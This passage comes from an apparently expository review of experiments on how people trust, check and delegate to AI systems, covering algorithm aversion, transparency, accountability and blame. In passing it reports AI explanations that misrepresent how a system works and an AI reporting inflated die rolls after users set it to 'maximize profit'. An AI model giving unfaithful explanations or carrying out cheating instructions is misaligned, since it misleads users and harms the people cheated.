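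Participants who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more. The paper's abstract and results indicate that self-confidence also predicted delegation after accounting for beliefs about the AI, although this contradicts its introduction. The coefficient on self-confidence was −1.54 (standard error 0.34), compared with 1.92 for belief in the AI. A person who was ten points more confident in herself had about 14% lower odds of delegating, and one who rated the AI ten points higher had about 21% higher odds.

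The two effects are similar in size, so a user who gains confidence in the AI and in herself at the same rate would delegate only slightly more. This fits John Lee's finding that operators of the simulated plant weighed trust against self-confidence.

### Why slow beliefs and sharp aversion can coexist

Biswas and colleagues describe algorithm aversion as a loss of trust larger than Bayesian updating would produce. But the 2015 experiments did not compare anyone's beliefs with a Bayesian benchmark, and a rough calculation suggests that beliefs in Study 1 changed about as much as Bayesian updating would predict. Suppose someone expects the model to be right 47% of the time and gives that expectation as much weight as eight observations. After seeing 15 forecasts at the model's true success rate of 18%, they should expect it to be right 28% of the time. People who watched only the model also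 ended at 28%, a large drop because their initial estimate was so high.

Initial expectations were even less realistic in Study 3b. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. People who had seen its forecasts still expected about 15. Their expectations were much lower but still too high, so one could call this an overreaction or an underreaction, depending on whether one looks at the size of the change or the remaining error.

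Another reason is that these experiments required an all-or-nothing choice, which a small change in belief can reverse. Suppose a programmer thinks her agent gets 82% of jobs right and that she gets 80% right. If her estimate of the agent carries the weight of ten observations, one error should lower it to about 75%. Even if she lowers it by only half that much, it falls to 78%, below her estimate of herself. If she always uses whichever she thinks is better, that four-point drop takes her from delegating everything to delegating nothing. Measured by weight of advice, the same change would have been a small adjustment.

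How visible an error is also matters. In the three-task experiment, people learned whether each answer was right or wrong, and the answers to picture questions were nearly always right. In the student forecasts, people could see how far off the model was, and it missed by 23 percentiles on average. Nobody could have predicted the students' careers precisely, so even the best possible model would have looked bad. People who watched only the model could not see that their own forecasts were worse.

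Finally, the experiments answer different questions. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen a model perform with people who had not. Everyone in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues saw the AI's results, so it cannot show whether seeing them made people delegate less. A person could learn slowly from each answer and still end up using the system less than someone who has never seen it fail.

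### From one task or system to the next

The three-task design also shows that people's ratings of an assistant partly carry over when it moves to new work. If one person rated the AI ten points higher than another at the end of a task, that person started the next task about three points higher, or four by a simpler calculation. So if two users of the same assistant finish the grammar task, one believing it is right 80% of the time and the other 40%, their estimates would be 12 to 17 points apart when they start planning travel.

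Some of that difference could reflect general optimism. Biswas and colleagues found that people's initial expectations were about eight points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of propensity to trust automation. But the AI's accuracy in the first task also predicted what people expected in the next, as long as the analysis left out their beliefs at the end of the first task. Because the order of tasks was random, this is better evidence that experience carried over.

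Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict. People knew that one assistant was doing all three tasks, and a system that makes careless mistakes in one kind of work may well make them in another. A user who knows nothing else about how the assistant plans travel should give some weight to how well it handles grammar. But this evidence can be badly misleading. If an agent is much better at text edits than at database changes, for example, a user who has only seen its text edits will expect too much of it when the database work begins.

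Distrust can spread between systems as well. Biswas and colleagues describe experiments by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. They also describe a 2025 study by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. The same behaviour from a person did less damage to their view of other people.

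Operators in the simulated pasteurisation plant did not judge the other controllers by the faulty one. Perhaps this was because each pump had its own controls and a track record the operators could observe, whereas people who know little about a new system except that it is "an AI" have to judge it by other AI systems they have encountered.

### Errors in both directions

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied over-reliance and under-reliance in the same people. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had up to ten seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received a recommendation, randomly correct or incorrect, from an AI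 or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

The paper counts switching to a wrong AI recommendation as automation bias, which happened in 9.0% of the public's trials and 3.9% of the cadets'. It counts failing to follow a correct recommendation as algorithm aversion, with rates of 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. By these figures, the AI misled the cadets less often, but they were no more willing to accept its help.

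The second pair of figures, for aversion, is doubtful. Both pairs appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where that type of error was impossible. For trials with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model estimates automation bias at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, about twice the first pair of figures. If the advice was correct in roughly half the trials, an aversion rate of 44.4% over all trials would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. But the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, so on most of those trials they would have given the right answer before the AI agreed with them. The aversion count therefore probably includes many people who kept a right answer, so it isn't evidence that aversion is common, or that it is equally common in both groups.

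The difference in automation bias between the cadets and the public looks more reliable, although military training may not be the cause. The public got only 52% right in the practice rounds, little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time young people had far more experience of AI.

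The cadets responded to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI mattered much less to the cadets, which is sensible because the two differed only in name. Participants received feedback in the practice rounds, before any advice, so the experiment measures how people treat a system whose mistakes they have not seen.

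### Winning people back

The best-known remedy for algorithm aversion is to give people some control over the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' results on a mathematics test, and told them all that a model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32% of people when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged or do without them, 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts.

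An increase of more than 40 percentage points is very large for such a small concession. People who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by less than 5 on average. They also made smaller errors and earned more than people who could not make changes, because the benefit of using the model outweighed any harm from their adjustments.

In a later experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts, and this made little difference to how many chose the model. People seem to want some say in the outcome and to be satisfied with a little. Being able to adjust the forecasts also means they no longer have to choose between the model and themselves. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) includes a wish for agency and control among the causes it considers. Such a wish fits the 2015 results, in which people chose themselves over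 the model when neither had a clear lead.

The first of these experiments was about prevention, because participants had read about the model's errors but had not watched it make any. In another experiment, participants received feedback, and those who could adjust the forecasts kept more of their confidence in the model after it erred and were more willing to keep using it. The first experiment took about 20 minutes, too short to show whether a user would still feel that way after a month of mistakes.

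Giving people some control over a system makes them use it more, which helps only if the system is good enough to rely on. The model in these experiments was better than its users. The option to make small changes might also persuade people to accept a model worse than they were, and a limit of 10 percentiles on those changes would then stop them from correcting its largest errors. Similarly, a programmer who can reword an agent's plan before approving it may feel in charge of a database change that she cannot judge.

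Correct answers after an error should also restore confidence, and beta-binomial updating predicts how many are needed. If a user believes that a system is right a share *m* of the time, it takes *m*/(1 − *m*) successes to make up for one failure. That is 4 successes if she believed it was right 80% of the time and 39 if she believed 97.5%, so recovery takes longer the more reliable the system seemed. Someone who updates at half speed needs the same number, because she discounts the failure as well as the successes. Someone who counts failures double needs twice as many. In the memory test by Yang and colleagues, about three good suggestions made up for a bad one.

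Successes can restore trust only if people see them, and people who have stopped using the system may not. Participants in the three-task experiment saw the AI's answer on every trial, including those they had chosen to do themselves, so they could notice if they had misjudged it. A programmer who has taken jobs back from her agent could have it do some of them on a test copy and compare the results, which would let her regain confidence in it without putting any records at risk.

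None of the systems in these experiments apologised. An apology alone gives the user no information about whether the next job will go better, so any trust it added would be unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. Explaining the error could be more useful if it helped the user predict which jobs the system will get wrong, much as understanding a fault helped the plant operators work around it.

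## Experiments on transparency

Designers who want people to judge a system better usually start by telling them more about it. They can publish its past accuracy, attach a confidence level to each answer, explain the answer, or show an agent's planned steps before it acts. People call all of these transparency, but they help with different decisions. A programmer could use an agent's record to decide whether to give it database work at all, and its confidence levels to decide which changes to check. An explanation might make each check quicker, and a plan would let her stop a bad job before it started.

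Many experiments on transparency measure only whether it makes people trust a system more, not whether it helps them trust the system when they should. Suppose an agent gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. If explanations lead her to accept 72 right answers and 16 wrong ones, she trusts the agent more but is worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If they lead her to accept 72 right answers and only 6 wrong ones, she trusts the agent more and her trust is better calibrated.

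### A record of past accuracy

A developer's accuracy figure comes from test data, and the system may do better or worse on a user's own work. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested what people do when the stated accuracy differs from the accuracy they observe. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. After each guess, they saw a model's prediction and could switch to it. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large data set. Halfway through the 40 predictions, everyone learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

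To do this without lying to anyone, the researchers built four models that differed in accuracy on other data but gave the same output for all 40 of these cases.

People switched to the model's answer more often when its stated accuracy was high. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before they received feedback at the halfway point, and about 1.4% afterwards. Paying people 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

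After the feedback, people in every group agreed with the model more often, including those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Those people should have agreed with it less if they were only comparing its score with its advertised accuracy. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's score with their own, since only 3.4% had matched or beaten it.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90% and the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 predictions right. After a score of 55%, the stated figure no longer made a significant difference. That was reasonable, because a model that was 90% accurate on such cases would do this badly only about once in 17,000 tries. After a perfect score, however, people who had read "60%" still followed the model less than people who had read "90%", even though a 60% model would get all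 20 right only about once in 27,000 tries. People seem to have discounted a high stated accuracy after a bad score more readily than a low one after a perfect score. The difference may only be one of degree, since in a third experiment, with stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the stated figure mattered even after a score of 55%.

Stating a model's accuracy can raise people's trust in it for no good reason. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a model's help, and they trusted it more when told its accuracy, even if that was 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Explaining the figure as a frequency removed almost all of the increase. However, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found that an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies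 to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain accuracy figures, and found that a better understanding of them did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

An overall accuracy figure can help someone decide whether to use a system, but they can't tell from it which of the system's answers are wrong.

### Confidence in a single answer

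A confidence level is an estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. Confidence levels are well calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Such estimates could save a user a lot of checking. In the programmer's case, where a mistake costs $100 and a $2 check catches 80% of mistakes, checking everything from a 95% accurate agent costs $3 a job on average. Suppose the agent marks half its jobs as "sure" and is right on 99% of those and 91% of the rest. If she checks only the unmarked jobs, her expected cost falls to $2.40 a job. But if the marks are uninformative and the agent is right on 95% of both groups, the same policy costs her $4 a job, which is more than the $3 she would spend by checking everything.

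*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the speed-dating task to study how 1,224 people respond to a model's confidence levels. Half of them saw a model that was 80% to 100% confident in every prediction, and the others saw one that was 50% to 80% confident. For some people in each half, the model got only 55% of the first 20 predictions right, so the more confident version was badly overconfident.

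Even so, before these people learned the model's score, they rated its predictions as about 7 percentage points more likely to be right when its confidence was high, although the predictions were the same. They switched to the model's answer only slightly more often, a difference that could be due to chance, and they did not report trusting the model more. Raising its stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased people's belief in the predictions by only 2.7 points, but it had a more reliable effect on how often they switched, which rose by 5.5 points.

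Miscalibrated confidence therefore made people's beliefs less accurate but had little effect on their decisions. However, each person saw only high or only low confidence levels, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can use confidence to tell good answers from bad ones. Rechkemmer and Yin describe an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which people trusted a model more in cases where it was more confident. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that calibrating trust was not enough to improve people's decisions. One possible reason is that a user who doubts the model's answer may not have a better one.

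Language models usually express confidence in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the engine hedged its answers in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

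A model can also sound confident without stating a confidence level. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. The amount of hedging matters less than whether it varies with accuracy, because a model that hedges every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

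### Explanations

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people in an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to correct for harsh and lenient graders. One group saw only their final grade. Another also read a short description of the adjustment, and a third read the description and saw the individual grades before and after the adjustment. Learners then answered four questions, and Kizilcec combined their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

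| What learners saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and description | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, description and individual grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Learners who received a disappointing grade had much lower trust unless they had read only the description. Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide neither too little information nor too much. This is plausible, but each row of the table covers only 30 to 39 people. Also, one of the four questions was about how well learners understood the grading, so a description could raise the trust score without affecting trust in the ordinary sense.

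Kizilcec's experiment measured only how much learners trusted the grading and did not test whether they could tell a fair grade from an unfair one. The description told learners that the algorithm adjusted for "easy/harsh graders", which probably reassured them, but it would have reassured a learner with an unfair grade just as much.

People may not notice when an explanation misrepresents how a system works. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared systems that were right 3%, 76% or 97% of the time, and varied how faithfully their explanations matched the reasons for their output. Accuracy affected trust more than faithfulness did. For the most accurate system, average reported trust was 2.7 whether its explanations were faithful or not. An unfaithful explanation could still mislead a user who relied on it to predict where the system would fail.

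A faithful explanation can also make a model's mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments with 3,800 people who predicted apartment prices with a model's help. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, but only some people could see how it calculated them. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at anticipating its output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the workings were also less likely to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

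Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people and an AI do better together than either does alone. Their 2021 paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used an AI about as accurate as its users, on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. Working with the AI improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, which is the first outcome in the example of the 80 right and 20 wrong answers, where trust rises and calibration gets worse.

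*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, published in 2023 by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, suggests why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. People also relied less on wrong answers when they stood to earn more for being right. They seem to have weighed the effort of checking against its benefit, much as the delegation rule recommends, so an explanation that takes as long to read as the problem takes to solve gives them no more reason to check.

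A count of the records before and after a database change would probably be more useful to the programmer than a paragraph explaining why the change is safe. She can compare two numbers in seconds, but she might have to read the code to check the explanation.

### Explanations and algorithm aversion

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts reduces algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing people how the model works also reduces it. The researchers asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 80 bicycles on average. About half saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, changed the forecast.

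Only 51% of people chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged or do without them, compared with 74% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles. The graphs made much less difference. Of the people who saw them, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who did not. By a rough calculation, that gap is consistent with anything from a 10-point fall to an 18-point rise, so the experiment can't rule out a useful effect. People who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors on average, 109 bicycles against 116, but Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed almost 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect that small.

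Giving people too much control can also cause problems. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, asked 230 people to review a model's forecasts of food sales at Walmart. One group saw only the forecasts. Another saw each forecast broken down into a general level, weekly and yearly patterns, and the effects of events such as holidays. A third group saw this breakdown and could also redraw some of its components.

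People who saw only the forecasts changed 86% of them, compared with 78% for people who saw the components and 62% for people who could redraw them. Making fewer changes was wise, because participants had no information about the products that the model lacked, and on average every group made the forecasts worse. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who could redraw components may have made fewer changes because they found the tool intimidating, but the changes they did make varied most in size.

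People who saw only the forecasts were the most satisfied and rated their understanding of the model highest, although Feddersen had expected people to prefer the more transparent tools. A company that judged transparency by customer satisfaction might therefore choose the least transparent version.

### Plans that look right

If an agent shows its plan before acting, the user can still prevent a mistake. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is very weak by current standards, and its plans for three of the tasks had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, and others could do both or neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan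 to produce the right outcome.

When people could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% of them trusted each flawed plan. They trusted the good plans no more often, with an average of about 87% for both kinds. The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in an earlier test had considered riskier, which should have made participants more suspicious. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they looked plausible.

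One of the flawed plans shows how this could happen. The user wanted the agent to make two currency transactions, and the plan put both in one step. But the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left out one of the transactions. The tutorial had explained this rule, but a person reading the plan would have seen both transactions and could easily have thought the plan was complete. At least 80% of people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it, and for them it never produced the right result.

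The paper's measure of calibration is too strict for one plan and too lenient for another. It counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan had a flaw, although the agent got the right result at least 72% of the time when people couldn't edit the plan. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, so people who trusted it counted as well calibrated. But the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, which people could not have foreseen from reading the plan, and it got the trip right only 6% of the time without help from the user.

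People noticed more problems after the agent had acted, when money in a real bank account would already have moved. Among those who could neither edit plans nor correct actions, 11% distrusted the currency plan and 48% distrusted its execution.

Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but lowered it from about 92% to 79% on an alarm-setting task where the plan was already correct. Letting people correct the agent's actions raised the success rate on the trip task from about 5% to more than 20%. Neither kind of involvement made people's trust better calibrated overall, and both made the work more demanding.

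Claude Code users often reject the agent's plans, so they may be more critical than these participants, perhaps because the plans are for their own projects. But a rejection rate doesn't show whether the rejected plans were the bad ones, which He and colleagues could check because they knew which plans had flaws.

### What the studies add up to

Most of the literature seems to find that transparency increases trust, but controlled experiments support this less consistently. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of claims that a language model extracted from research papers. The 2026 version contains 308,802 claims from 31,741 papers, and the most frequent causal claim is about transparency and trust. Of the 103 such claims from uncontrolled observation, such as surveys, 94 were that trust increased with transparency, 7 that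 it decreased and 2 that there was no effect. Of the 14 from controlled experiments, 8 were that trust increased and 6 that there was no effect.

In a survey, people who like a system may rate it as both transparent and trustworthy, even if neither opinion caused the other. An increase in trust with greater transparency is therefore much less common in experiments, where researchers decide who receives the information.

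These counts don't measure the size of an effect, because a claim that trust rose a little counts the same as a claim that it rose a lot. A study of 50 people counts as much as a study of 2,000, and "no effect" may only mean that a study was too small to find one. Some papers contribute several claims. The label "transparency" may cover anything from a published accuracy figure to a full explanation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the counts don't estimate a combined effect or explain the difference between experiments and other studies. Even a large effect on trust would not show that people trusted the right systems.

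Two studies show why it matters which outcome researchers measure. In one, people explored data with suggestions from an AI. The AI's level of transparency did not significantly change how much people said they trusted it, but they used more of its suggestions on the harder task, where the suggestions were less accurate. In the other, twelve medical experts assessed an AI's proposals for treating diseases with existing drugs. Explanations made the experts more accurate and more confident, but also slower. Useful explanations might have these effects, though twelve people are too few to settle much.

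*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, examined performance rather than trust. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI explained its answers or displayed its confidence made no significant difference to this gap.

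People working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is likely because people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong, while less able people overrule it at the wrong times. If so, a user who is worse than her agent at a task might get better results by accepting its answers than by reading its explanations and deciding for herself. But the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before agents that carry out long jobs became common. Most involved judging one answer at a time, so a bad answer could do little damage before someone saw it.

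## Experiments on blame, accountability and unfair outcomes

In most experiments on explanations and confidence levels, a person who accepts a wrong answer loses a few cents at most and never has to justify the decision, but at work somebody usually has to. If a programmer's AI agent deletes customer records, her employer may ask why she let it run, the customers may blame the company that made it, and her colleagues may blame the AI itself. Who people expect to be blamed could affect how much they delegate, however reliable they think the system is.

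### Making users answer for their errors

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often an automated aid leads people into mistakes. Eighty students did simulated flying tasks, such as watching gauges and responding when one entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their other instruments were always right.

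Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. They relied on the aid too readily even though they underestimated its accuracy, which they put at about 82% when it was actually 94%. Overall, they still did better with the aid, handling 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for students who had only the instruments.

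In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on whether accountability reduces such errors. Participants who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than those who were accountable for something else or not at all. This suggests that a firm shouldn't expect its programmers to check their agents more carefully if it holds them accountable only for speed.

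Accountability had less effect on professionals. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that making professional pilots accountable in a flight simulation did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel more accountable. Pilots already know they are responsible for a flight, so an experiment may not be able to make them feel much more accountable.

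Accountability may matter most when the system is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only if they were not held accountable.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability in people working with automation, and ran another with 40 participants. Half expected an interview after playing a simulation alongside an automated agent, and half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in their scores and in how many resources they shared with the agent. Accountability may not explain these differences, because people who think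 nobody is collecting data may simply stop trying. Those who expected an interview also did not rate themselves as significantly more prepared to justify their decisions, so it isn't clear that they felt more accountable. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) appear to describe the same experiment in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*.

These experiments measured how well people worked with a system the researchers gave them. They suggest that accountability can make people check more, but they don't show whether it makes people delegate less. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest that it could, because people who expect to justify a decision examine advice more critically. Such people may therefore judge an algorithm more harshly than a human adviser for an accuracy rate that is high but imperfect.

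### Overriding a good algorithm to look skilled

Accountability can also make decisions worse, because people may try to look competent instead of being right. Wilkins cites a review of research on accountability between people, which found that accountability usually helped most when people did not know their audience. An employee generally knows hers, and she may want her manager to think she is better than the software.

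Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models how workers' concern for their reputations affects their use of an algorithm's forecasts. Suppose half of a firm's analysts are skilled and get yes-or-no forecasts right 90% of the time, while the other half are right 60% of the time. Each analyst knows how good she is, but her manager doesn't. The firm gives them all an algorithm that is right 80% of the time. Each analyst forms an opinion, sees the algorithm's forecast and then submits her own. The manager sees both forecasts and later learns the outcome. The analyst cares only about convincing him that she is skilled.

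The firm would do best, with 85% of its forecasts right, if skilled analysts used their own judgment and unskilled analysts copied the algorithm. But if only skilled analysts overrode the algorithm, an override would prove that an analyst was skilled, even if her forecast turned out wrong. Unskilled analysts would therefore start overriding it too. As more did, an override would be weaker evidence of skill, until an unskilled analyst who disagreed with the algorithm expected to look equally good whether she followed it or not.

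Solving Weitzner's equations for these figures shows that an unskilled analyst who disagrees with the algorithm overrides it about 55% of the time, although it is right in 73% of such cases. The manager begins by thinking there is a 50% chance that she is skilled, and then revises his opinion as follows:

| What the analyst did | Her forecast was right | Her forecast was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the algorithm | 73% | 31% |
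| Agreed with the algorithm | 54% | 13% |

Repeating the algorithm's mistake hurts an analyst's reputation more than making one of her own, because a skilled analyst would probably have noticed that the algorithm was wrong. The firm's forecasts are right only 79.5% of the time, so the firm would do slightly better using the algorithm alone. In Weitzner's own example, where the accuracies are 62%, 55% and 60%, unskilled workers who disagree with the algorithm follow it only 1.5% of the time.

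Weitzner cites two findings that fit the model. In one study, 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. In another, patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. But the judges may just have been mistaken, and the patients' ratings don't show that doctors changed their decisions to protect their reputations. A direct test would vary whether the manager can see the algorithm's forecast. If he can't, he doesn't know when an analyst has overridden it, and in the model she has no reputational reason to override it. Weitzner points out that hiding the forecast would be hard in practice, since the people who maintain an algorithm will want to see its output.

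Concern for reputation cannot explain the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, because their participants had no manager to impress and earned more for accurate forecasts. The model also assumes that people know how skilled they are, but those participants overestimated their own accuracy. At most, concern for reputation gives employees another reason to reject good advice.

### Who gets the blame for a crash

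Awad et al. (2020) studied blame in five experiments on cars that a person and a machine control together. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. Either the person or the machine was driving, and the other was supposed to step in if the driver made a mistake. Participants rated how much each was to blame on a 100-point scale and, in the first three experiments, how much each had caused the death.

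When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver. In the first experiment, a driver who swerved into the pedestrian for no reason scored about 64 points higher than one who kept to a safe course, and it made little difference which of them was human.

When the first driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the second failed to step in, people blamed the human driver more than the automated one.

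| Study | People in the analysis | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | A short description | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one person or five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 points |

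The last result is the best guide to public opinion in the United States. Awad and colleagues stress that the human received more blame in 33 of 40 demographic groups, but the gap was only 2.6 points, which would probably not matter much to a jury. The larger gaps come from studies of online volunteers who read short descriptions.

In the second experiment, participants also blamed the machine less when a human was supposed to be monitoring it. A fully automated car that hit a pedestrian scored 75.6, while a machine with a human monitor scored 59.5 for the same mistake.

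The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a failure can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even when the operator had little control over what happened. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

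The car experiments support only part of Elish's argument. People did not blame human drivers who had done nothing wrong, so being the nearest human is not enough to attract blame. However, the driver who failed to step in had to watch a machine that hardly ever goes wrong, the kind of task Bainbridge considered nearly impossible. The experiments did not vary how much time that driver had to react. The evidence for Elish's view would be stronger if participants blamed a driver with half a second to react as much as one with ten seconds.

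Awad and colleagues suggest that blame could affect how people drive, though they did not ask participants whether they would use an automated car. Someone who expects people to blame the machine for a crash might choose a more automated system, or might avoid correcting it in case the correction makes her responsible. Awad and colleagues mention a similar suspicion about judges, who may rely too much on risk scores because a score gives them some protection if someone they release commits a crime. A programmer might likewise approve an agent's doubtful change because rejecting it would make any delay her fault.

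### Guarantees and test labels

The company that makes a system could also accept responsibility by promising to pay for the system's mistakes, which would reduce the user's loss in the delegation rule. When a mistake costs $100, the programmer should stop checking once her agent is right 97.5% of the time. If the maker pays half of each loss, she should stop at 95%. Her costs would fall, but more of the agent's mistakes would get through, increasing any harm to customers that the guarantee did not cover.

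A guarantee can also be good evidence of reliability, because it costs more to offer on an unreliable agent. If the maker covered half of the $100 loss from every unchecked mistake, it would pay an average of $2.50 a job for an agent that was right 95% of the time, but only 50 cents for one that was right 99% of the time. Users can therefore learn something from the offer even if they never make a claim, as long as the company has the money to pay and cannot easily dispute what counts as a mistake.

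A maker can easily announce that its system has passed tests, but people may ignore the announcement. In the aircraft identification experiment by Kahn and colleagues, a statement that the adviser had been extensively tested influenced the cadets but barely affected the public. The statement left out who had done the testing and what they had found, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to an independent audit.

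### Cheating through a machine

People may also delegate a task to avoid doing something dishonest themselves. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, a 2006 paper by Mary Cummings, argues that a decision aid can act as a "moral buffer" that weakens its user's sense of responsibility for what happens.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are more dishonest when they delegate to AI, using a standard measure of cheating. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, while someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

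In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote a rule telling the machine what to report for each number, about 50% of those who chose example reports to train it, and about 15% of those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues explain that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without asking for it outright.

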